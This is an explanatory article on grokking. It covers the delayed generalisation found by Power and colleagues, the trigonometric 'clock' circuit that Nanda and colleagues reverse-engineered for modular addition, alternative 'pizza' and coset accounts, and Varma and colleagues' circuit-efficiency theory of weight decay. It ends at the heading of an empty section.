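# Grokking and circuit efficiency: why test accuracy can rise long after training loss has converged

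## What grokking is and why it is puzzling

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training data early, generalises poorly for a long time, and then, with further training, reaches high accuracy on examples outside the training data. In the best-known case, accuracy on those examples took about a thousand times as long to finish rising as accuracy on the training data. Five researchers then at OpenAI found and named the pattern. They presented it in 2021 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR (Power, Burda and colleagues, *Grokking*, 2021), but later work usually cites their fuller paper of January 2022 (Power, Burda and colleagues, *Grokking*, 2022). The word comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it to mean an understanding so complete that the person merges with the thing understood.

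Researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a network needs before it can add any two numbers, and they left some runs going for days instead of hours. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Alethea Power says that a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training. In both accounts, the network seemed to have failed when the researchers would normally have stopped training it.

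### Loss, logits and weight decay

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. In the tasks considered here, the input is a pair of symbols, and the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

Researchers divide their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, which they don't train on (Power and colleagues call it the validation set). Accuracy is the share of right answers. High training accuracy is weak evidence of generalisation because a network can achieve it by memorising the answers, so researchers measure generalisation by test accuracy.

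Accuracy is too coarse to train on, because it changes only when an answer flips from wrong to right. Training therefore uses a smoother quantity, the loss. The softmax function first turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct answer, averaged over the D training examples:

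$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,y^*)} \log \frac{\exp(o^{y^*}(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(o^{y'}(x))}$$

Here o^y(x) is the logit of answer y on input x, and y* is the correct answer. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One such update is a step, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch.

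The loss goes on falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling. Take a task with 113 possible answers, and suppose that on every training example the 112 wrong answers have a logit of 0 while the correct one has a logit that grows:

| Logit of the correct answer | Its probability | Cross-entropy loss | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.74 | 100% |
| 5 | 57% | 0.56 | 100% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.0051 | 100% |
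| 20 | 99.99998% | 0.0000002 | 100% |

Every row has perfect accuracy because the correct logit is always the highest, but the loss shrinks by a factor of about 16 million from the top row to the bottom. Once a network answers every training example correctly, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by scaling up the logits, which in a typical network means larger weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from this fact in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

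Weight decay pulls the other way. It is a training penalty that continually draws the weights towards zero, and its size depends on the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5.) The total loss is the cross-entropy plus a constant α times half the squared norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

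where θ stands for all the weights together. Most of the experiments below use AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that shrinks each weight directly at every step instead of adding the penalty to the loss, but the pull is much the same. What matters for grokking is the balance between the two terms. In the table, going from a logit of 10 to one of 20 saves only 0.005 of cross-entropy. By then there is almost nothing left to gain from a better fit, and even a small penalty on the norm can decide which way the weights move. Plots of training loss usually show the cross-entropy alone, so a slow fall in the norm does not appear on them.

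### What Power and colleagues found

Power and colleagues trained a neural network on tables of binary operations, which are rules that take two symbols and return a third. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials in two variables, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. The researchers trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest, which they compare to filling in a Sudoku. The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens).

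Power and colleagues' main result comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. They ran this experiment without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin, so any account of grokking that relies on weight decay must also explain this result.

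The number of steps between high training accuracy and high test accuracy depends strongly on how much of the table the network trains on. For the composition of permutations, Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% test accuracy over seven random starts. When the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened that time by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the whole table, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by roughly five to eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

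A smaller training set usually lowers a network's final accuracy. Here the final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of sizes, and only the time to reach it grew as the set shrank. This held only within limits that differed by task. On one cubic polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Of the training variations the team compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed relative to most of the others.

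Later measurements also show that grokking takes longer with less training data, but they differ on how steeply the time rises. Varma and colleagues describe it as rising faster than exponentially as the data shrink, and list the reason as an unsolved puzzle. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a gentler curve to 297 runs that grokked, with time proportional to the training fraction to the power −2.04. On that formula, doubling the fraction cuts the time about fourfold, and going from 30% to 25% lengthens it by less than half. The two results may describe different ranges of training-set size. Power and colleagues measured close to the smallest training set that worked, whereas the fit to successful runs leaves out those that had not grokked when training stopped. Including them would probably steepen the curve at small fractions. These results also do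 not show that more data always speeds up generalisation, a question that *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines for training sets already large enough to generalise.

Experimenters thus choose the training fraction so that they can see the effect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, explaining that the characteristic delay disappears with larger fractions.

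### The running task: addition modulo 113

Much of the work on what happens inside a grokking network uses the same task, addition modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 57 + 80 = 137 gives 24. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the standard version of the experiment. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and tested it on the rest. Each update used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. The same happened from five different random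 starts. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss vanished. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (any method that discourages needlessly complex or large-weight solutions), these networks did not grok, unlike the division network of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues use the same modulus and network size.

The result is easy to reproduce. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) keeps these settings but changes the operation to multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. The network fitted its 3,763 training pairs by about epoch 500, and its test loss fell sharply between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. A similar result is expected because multiplication modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. Power and colleagues pointed out that the two tasks are therefore equivalent for a network that receives arbitrary tokens.

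Because a + b equals b + a, some of the 12,769 pairs are in the test set while their mirror images are in the training set, and a network could get those right by storing answers and ignoring order. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) removes this overlap by keeping only the 6,328 pairs in which the first number is larger. Mirror images cannot explain grokking in the standard version, because at a training fraction of 30% they would raise test accuracy to roughly 30%, far below 100%.

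### Why the late rise was a surprise

These networks first overfit. They fit the peculiarities of their training examples, so their training loss keeps falling while their test loss begins to rise. Engineers usually stop training at about that point. Early on, a grokking run can't be distinguished from ordinary overfitting. In the division experiment, the test loss got worse for almost 100,000 steps, so an engineer following the usual practice would have stopped the run long before the test loss began to fall.

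The source of the improvement is also unclear. The test examples are not used in training, so gradient descent receives no signal that the test answers are wrong. The training examples supply almost no signal either, because the network already answers them correctly and with high confidence. Power and colleagues also showed that networks can store answers without learning a rule. They shuffled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, so that no simple rule could cover them, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. A network that can do this does not need the rule to fit the data, and one would expect its weights to settle once it has fit them. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple who took no part in the work, raised the practical concern with MIT Technology Review: "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

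Grokking partly resembles double descent, an earlier surprising finding about overfitting. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2018 that as some models grow, their test error falls, rises and then falls again. Later work found the same pattern when a model of fixed size trains for longer. The test loss in the division experiment also has this second descent. Power and colleagues thought grokking might still be a different phenomenon, because the second descent came so long after the training loss had become small, in some experiments tens of thousands of epochs later, and because test accuracy stayed near chance until it rose, without falling first.

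Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and colleagues have argued that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon, and Langosco told MIT Technology Review that an explanation ought to cover both. *Two Speeds of Learning* also analyses them in a single framework. Alicia Curth and colleagues dispute double descent itself, arguing that it is an artefact of measuring a model's complexity by counting its parameters. As descriptions, at least, the two remain distinct. Grokking is a delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy in a single training run, whereas double descent describes the shape of an error curve, which may be plotted against model size instead of training time.

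Vikrant Varma told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that he worked on grokking because whoever understood it might learn something general about which programs gradient descent finds. An explanation has to answer two questions. First, what changes inside the network between the early state, when it fits the training data but fails elsewhere, and the late state, when it is right almost everywhere? Second, what drives that change once the training loss is near its minimum? Varma and colleagues answer the second question with efficiency, the idea that a mechanism computing the true rule needs a smaller parameter norm to produce logits of a given size than a mechanism storing answers. The first question has a firmer answer, because Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a grokked network and found that it added numbers using sines and cosines.

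## How a grokked network does modular addition

On an ordinary clock, 10 plus 3 is 1, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues found that their grokked transformer adds in roughly this way. It places the two numbers on a circle as angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how close it is to the total. They call this procedure Fourier multiplication, while Varma and colleagues call it the trigonometric algorithm.

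### The algorithm, step by step

The network first turns each number a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle ωa. Here ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. As a runs from 0 to 112, the point travels round the circle k times. The network does this for a handful of frequencies at once, and Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies.

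Next it finds the angle of the sum. It has no angles to add, only sines and cosines, but two identities from school trigonometry give what it needs:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Going past 112 causes no trouble, because a full turn of the circle brings the point back to where it was.

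Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where 9 leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1 each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 5 has the coordinates (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 has (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) lies at about 103 degrees, which is exactly where the number 2 sits. The scores of all seven candidates are then:

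| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that come close at one frequency score much lower at the other.

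With 113 candidates, a single frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both, with 0.994 and 0.961, but gets a negative score at frequency 52. A low loss requires a wide gap between the right logit and the others, and the network can easily widen that gap by adding a few more waves.

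Neural networks don't naturally multiply two inputs together, since most of their layers only add up weighted inputs. In this transformer the products come mainly from attention, which moves information from the two numbers to the position where the network outputs its answer. Each of the four attention heads draws on a and b in proportions that are themselves waves in a and b. Two of the heads multiply these proportions by the waves they are moving, which produces terms such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb). The other two seem only to make the waves larger. A layer of 512 neurons then completes the sines and cosines of a + b, and the output weights apply the third identity.

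### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern over the 113 numbers into sines and cosines and measures how much of each it contains. A network that stored its answers in no particular order would be expected to contain all 56 possible frequencies. The trained embeddings contained substantial amounts of only six, and the later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same few frequencies appeared in the attention heads, the neurons and the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

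They then checked the individual steps. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. A single term in cos(ω(a+b)) or sin(ω(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of what the neurons contributed to each pattern. The sum of five cosines that the algorithm predicts explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits, counted over every pair of inputs and every answer.

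Ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network's computation and measure the effect, are stronger evidence than a formula's close fit, because a formula can fit well and still miss what the network relies on. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten patterns from the neurons' output and keeping the rest raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. The network therefore depends on these waves, and the rest is noise that slightly hurts its performance.

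Four more networks, trained from different random initial weights, gave the same result, with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks. Varma and colleagues report that a network's key frequencies are typically the ones that were strongest in its initial weights.

### Three phases of training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each earlier step of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually and track a capability before it appears in test accuracy.

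Restricted loss is the network's loss when its logits keep only a constant and the waves of the key frequencies. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed from the logits and everything else is kept. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little damage to a network that has memorised, but a network that uses the trigonometric algorithm can no longer answer even its training examples. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for examples it had first memorised.

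In the main run, the two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network hardly uses the frequencies it will later rely on. During circuit formation, it builds the trigonometric algorithm and gradually switches to using it on the training examples. This takes 8,000 steps, during which training loss and test loss stay roughly flat. The sum of the squared weights falls during this phase, which is why Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay drives it. The sum falls much faster during cleanup, as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. Test accuracy rises only in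 this last phase, when the generalising circuit is already largely complete. All five random starts finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

A slow change inside the network appears as a jump in accuracy because the logits of the two circuits add up, and accuracy depends only on which total is highest. Suppose that on some unseen pair the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 8, while the generalising circuit gives the right answer a logit that grows steadily from 0. Leaving aside the other 111 answers, the network is still wrong when the right answer's logit reaches 7, although the generalising circuit has done most of its growing by then, and becomes right once that logit passes 8. Since the generalising circuit applies one rule to every pair, thousands of unseen pairs switch to the right answer within a short stretch of training.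 Cleanup hastens the switch by lowering the wrong answer's logit at the same time. On the training pairs both circuits favour the right answer, so training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

The test loss changes less abruptly than the accuracy, but its curve bends at the same point. In this example, the loss falls from about 8 to 4 as the correct logit grows from 0 to 4, and from 0.02 to 0.0003 as it grows from 12 to 16. On the logarithmic scale researchers generally use for loss, the first change is barely visible and the second is a steep drop.

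Nanda and colleagues found further support for this account when they filtered the logits during training to keep only the key frequencies. The network was more accurate on the task with this filter than without it. It could already generalise before its test accuracy rose, but the output of its memorising components masked this ability.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained the same kind of transformer on addition modulo 97 and found a late simplification that fits the idea of cleanup. All their networks fitted the training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95%. They tracked the effective rank of the weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions a layer uses. It fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. Before the transition,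 each weight matrix needed at least 27 to 53 directions to keep the network's outputs nearly unchanged. Afterwards 8 to 13 were enough, which is close to the ten patterns in Nanda and colleagues' network. Forcing the weights to have a low rank from the start did not make grokking happen earlier and sometimes prevented it, so Mehendale and Chopra regard the simplification as a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

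The two progress measures depend on the key frequencies, which are known only after the run is over. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier stages of training. Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he tried very hard to understand the final network, and that what happened during training then "just fell out". For modular addition, researchers can avoid needing the key frequencies by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves look much the same, but this method still requires knowing that the network will use waves.

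The appearance of waves also doesn't guarantee that a network will grok. Besides their transformer, Mehendale and Chopra trained a simpler network without attention and measured how periodic its neurons were. Periodicity rose before test accuracy did, but it also rose in every network that never generalised. This is evidence against using periodicity as an early warning, though not direct evidence against using restricted and excluded loss, which measure how well the waves predict the correct answer, not just whether they are present.

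### Splitting the logits in two

Varma and colleagues needed a measure of both circuits at once, because their explanation is about the balance between them. They collect the network's logits for every pair of inputs and every answer into one long list, Z, with 113³ entries. For each of the 56 frequencies they make a second list of the same length, whose entries are cos(ω(a+b−c)). The trigonometric part of the logits is whatever these 56 lists can account for, and the remainder counts as memorisation:

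$$Z_{\text{trig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{56} (Z\cdot \hat{Z}_k)\,\hat{Z}_k, \qquad Z_{\text{mem}} = Z - Z_{\text{trig}}$$

Here Ẑ_k is the list for frequency k, scaled to length 1. Using all 56 frequencies removes the need to know the key ones in advance. The team measures the strength of each circuit as the logit that its part gives to the correct answer.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Nobody has worked out how the network memorises, so they could not isolate the memorising circuit directly, and they assume that everything non-trigonometric belongs to it. The split is also biased. Both circuits give the correct answer a high logit on training examples, so their outputs resemble each other, and the trigonometric part picks up some of the memorising circuit's output. The method therefore tends to overestimate the generalising circuit and underestimate the memorising one. In some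 runs, the supposed memorising circuit even gave correct training answers large negative logits, which makes little sense if it stores them. Finally, the measure uses only the correct answer's logit, so it does not show whether the wrong answers have equally high ones.

The team followed one randomly chosen run. By step 200 training accuracy was perfect, test loss had risen and the parameter norm was at its peak, which suggests a strong memorising circuit. Up to step 1,500 the logits from both circuits grew even as the norm fell, possibly because the network was shedding weights that did nothing. By then the generalising circuit had the larger logit. Test loss started to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

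The generalising circuit thus seems to have been ahead for about 2,000 steps before the test loss responded. Part of that lag may come from the bias in the measure. It may also arise because the memorising circuit produces wrong answers on unseen pairs, which a measure of correct logits does not capture. This second explanation fits what happened after step 4,000, when the test loss kept falling even though the memorising circuit's correct logit was already near zero and the generalising circuit's had begun to decline. Varma and colleagues infer that the network was still removing the wrong logits left over from memorisation, which is the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues describe. This is one run with an imperfect measure, and the team says it helped them form their theory. They test the theory mainly with other experiments.

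### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

A network can add correctly without using the algorithm above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two methods that both start by placing the numbers on a circle. One, which they call the clock, is the method of Nanda and colleagues. The other, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so a network can tell the answer from the line the midpoint is on, like telling which slice of a pizza a topping is on. This method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, and doesn't require multiplying the inputs.

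The two methods give different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. In the modulo 7 example, 5 and 4 are neighbours on the circle, so their midpoint is far from the centre and the factor is 0.90. The pair 6 and 3 has the same answer, 2, but the numbers are almost opposite each other. Their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor drops to 0.22 and the right answer barely stands out from the rest. At frequency 2, the same pair has a factor of 0.90, which solves the problem. Having several circles therefore matters more for a pizza network than for a clock network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of the pairs correctly.

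Two tests distinguish the clock method from the pizza method. The pizza method uses only the sum of the two points, so a small change to either point has the same effect on the logits. In the clock method, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two points' effects was 99% in a transformer with constant attention and 33% in a standard one. The second test checks whether the correct logit depends on the difference between a and b, as the pizza formula requires. It does in the network with constant attention and hardly does in the standard one. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even if it describes the wrong algorithm.

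Zhong and colleagues could move a network from one method to the other by turning its attention up or down, and the change was sharp. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. These results leave the original finding in place for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. It had full attention, two of its heads visibly multiplied waves together, and the clock formula explained 95% of its logits. But it would be wrong to conclude that grokking on modular addition always produces a clock. In fact only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy in these experiments had properly circular embeddings, and in deeper ones the share was about 6–12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those solutions for later study. (The criterion for a circle was strict, and many of the networks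 had weakened attention, so the share among standard transformers may differ.)

Varma and colleagues' method of splitting the logits assumes that the network uses the clock algorithm, because the trigonometric part contains only clock terms. If a pizza network had memorised nothing, the method would still attribute roughly a quarter of the variation in its logits to memorisation. This is probably a small problem for their own transformers, which have standard attention, but the split would need changing for other designs.

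Researchers also disagree about how networks solve other tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule, meeting a few conditions, for combining any two of them. Modular addition is one example, and the permutations of five objects are another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle, which gives the clock algorithm. They concluded that their networks consistently learned this algorithm, but that the representations and the order in which they developed varied arbitrarily between networks.

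In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and came to a different conclusion. They found circuits built on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that make up a group. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects can be sorted by where they send the first object, giving five blocks of 24. If one permutation moves the first object to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combined permutation must be in the block that sends the first object to place 5. With enough facts of this kind, the network can identify the combined permutation without multiplying matrices.

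The numbers modulo 6 divide into blocks such as {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, but 113 is prime, so the numbers modulo 113 have no exact blocks that this method could use. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks use approximate blocks instead. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron with that frequency responds to a run of neighbours, such as the right answer and the answers 8 and 16 away from it. At frequency 35, the neighbours are 42 apart. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different set, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all of them.

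The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose answers are scored on a scale where each frequency contributes at most 1. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer more than 0.4 above every other. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five frequencies. In clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew with the modulus as the theory predicts.

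This reconciles the accounts at a fairly high level. Clocks and pizzas use their waves in the same way but still compute them by different means. For permutations, McCracken and colleagues note that the findings of Stander and colleagues fit because exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, but they offer a universal algorithm for all groups as a conjecture to test. The efficiency explanation does not depend on whether that conjecture is true. Varma and colleagues use "generalising circuit" for a family of mechanisms that compute the rule, and they suspect that these mechanisms need different parameter norms, depending for instance on their key frequencies.

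## The circuit-efficiency explanation

Within a single circuit, larger logits reduce cross-entropy but need larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a shift between circuits that lowers both cross-entropy and the penalty. The network moves from a memorising circuit to a generalising one, which needs a smaller parameter norm to give confident answers.

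### From the loss to test accuracy

The argument starts from the fact that a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. Varma and colleagues prove this by rewriting the loss in terms of the gaps between wrong and right logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{(x,y^*)} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y^*} \exp\big(o^{y'}(x) - o^{y^*}(x)\big)\Big)$$

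When the network classifies every training example correctly, every gap is negative. Scaling up the logits makes each gap more negative, so every term shrinks. If the network gets an example wrong, that example has a positive gap, and larger logits can increase its loss. With weight decay, the weights settle where a small increase in their norm would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the cross-entropy.

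Suppose a network contains two circuits that both answer the training examples correctly. Their logits add, so one more unit of correct logit reduces cross-entropy by the same amount whichever circuit it comes from. But it adds less to the penalty if it comes from the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that needs less norm to produce it. As long as the circuits differ in efficiency, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other, while training accuracy stays at 100%. If the more efficient circuit computes the true rule, test accuracy rises as a side effect.

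Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce logits of the same size. Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients.

1. **A generalising circuit.** The network can fit the training data either with a memorising circuit, which fails on unseen inputs, or with a generalising circuit, which gets them right.
2. **Efficiency.** The generalising circuit reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
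3. **Slow learning.** The generalising circuit takes longer to develop, so the memorising circuit is stronger early in training.

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had already found the generalising circuit and shown that it keeps growing long after training accuracy is perfect. Efficiency was the part of the explanation with the least direct support. Varma and colleagues argue that efficiency depends on the size of the training set.

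### Efficiency in a simple model

To check the reasoning, Varma and colleagues built a mathematical model in which each circuit C_i is a fixed function from inputs to logits. They scale the circuits so that all produce the same average logit, and P_i is the parameter norm that circuit i needs to do so. A lower P_i means a more efficient circuit. Each circuit has a strength w_i, zero or more, that multiplies its logits, and the network's logits are the sum of these scaled logits. The paper calls w_i a weight, but it applies to a whole circuit, not to a single connection. Training changes only the strengths.

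The model also needs a rule for how the norm grows with the strength. Varma and colleagues take theirs from a simple type of network with κ layers, whose neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, with no constant terms added. Doubling every parameter in such a network doubles the effect of each layer, which multiplies the final output by 2 to the power κ. With three layers, eight times the output needs only twice the norm. In general, a circuit of strength w_i has a norm of w_i^(1/κ)·P_i, and the total loss is

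$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\big)^2$$

Varma and colleagues use P_i to measure efficiency because it belongs to the circuit itself and does not depend on how far training has progressed. By contrast, the ratio of a circuit's current logits to its current norm changes as the circuit grows. If κ = 1.2 and the generalising circuit has half the P of the memorising one, the generalising circuit is twice as efficient at equal strength. Yet it produces less logit per unit of norm than the memorising circuit while it has less than 1/64 of that circuit's strength.

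Their main theorem states how the strengths divide when the total loss is at its lowest. It assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples. The cross-entropy then depends only on the sum of the strengths, and what remains is to find the cheapest way to make up that sum. The answer depends on κ:

- If κ is 2 or more, every circuit less efficient than the best one has a strength of zero.
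- If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The threshold is 2 because weight decay penalises the square of the norm. In this model a circuit's contribution to the penalty is proportional to P_i² times w_i^(2/κ). When κ is 1, doubling a circuit's strength multiplies that contribution by four, so each extra unit of logit adds more penalty than the one before. The loss is then lowest when every circuit supplies some of the logit, because a circuit's first units add little penalty. When κ is 4, doubling the strength raises the contribution by only about 41%. Each extra unit adds less penalty than the one before, so the loss is lowest when one circuit supplies all of the logit. When κ is exactly 2, every unit from a given circuit adds the same penalty, and the most efficient circuit always adds the least per unit. Filan compared the first two cases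 to investing, where one spreads money over several projects if returns diminish and puts it all into the best project if they increase. The theorem also covers penalties on other powers of the norm, with the threshold equal to the power.

For κ below 2, the exact division follows from setting the cost of the last unit equal for both circuits:

$$P_{\text{gen}}^2\, w_{\text{gen}}^{2/\kappa-1} = P_{\text{mem}}^2\, w_{\text{mem}}^{2/\kappa-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{w_{\text{gen}}}{w_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

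If the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, the generalising circuit ends up 4 times as strong at κ = 1, 64 times at κ = 1.5 and about 262,000 times at κ = 1.8. As κ approaches 2, the mixture becomes hard to distinguish from the generalising circuit alone.

The theorem identifies the best division of strength between the two circuits but does not show whether gradient descent will reach it. In this model, a network that only memorises is stuck when κ is above 2, because adding a very weak generalising circuit would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the cross-entropy, even though a full switch would lower the loss. Varma told Filan that the theory mostly describes where training ends up and explains much less about how it gets there.

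### The simulation

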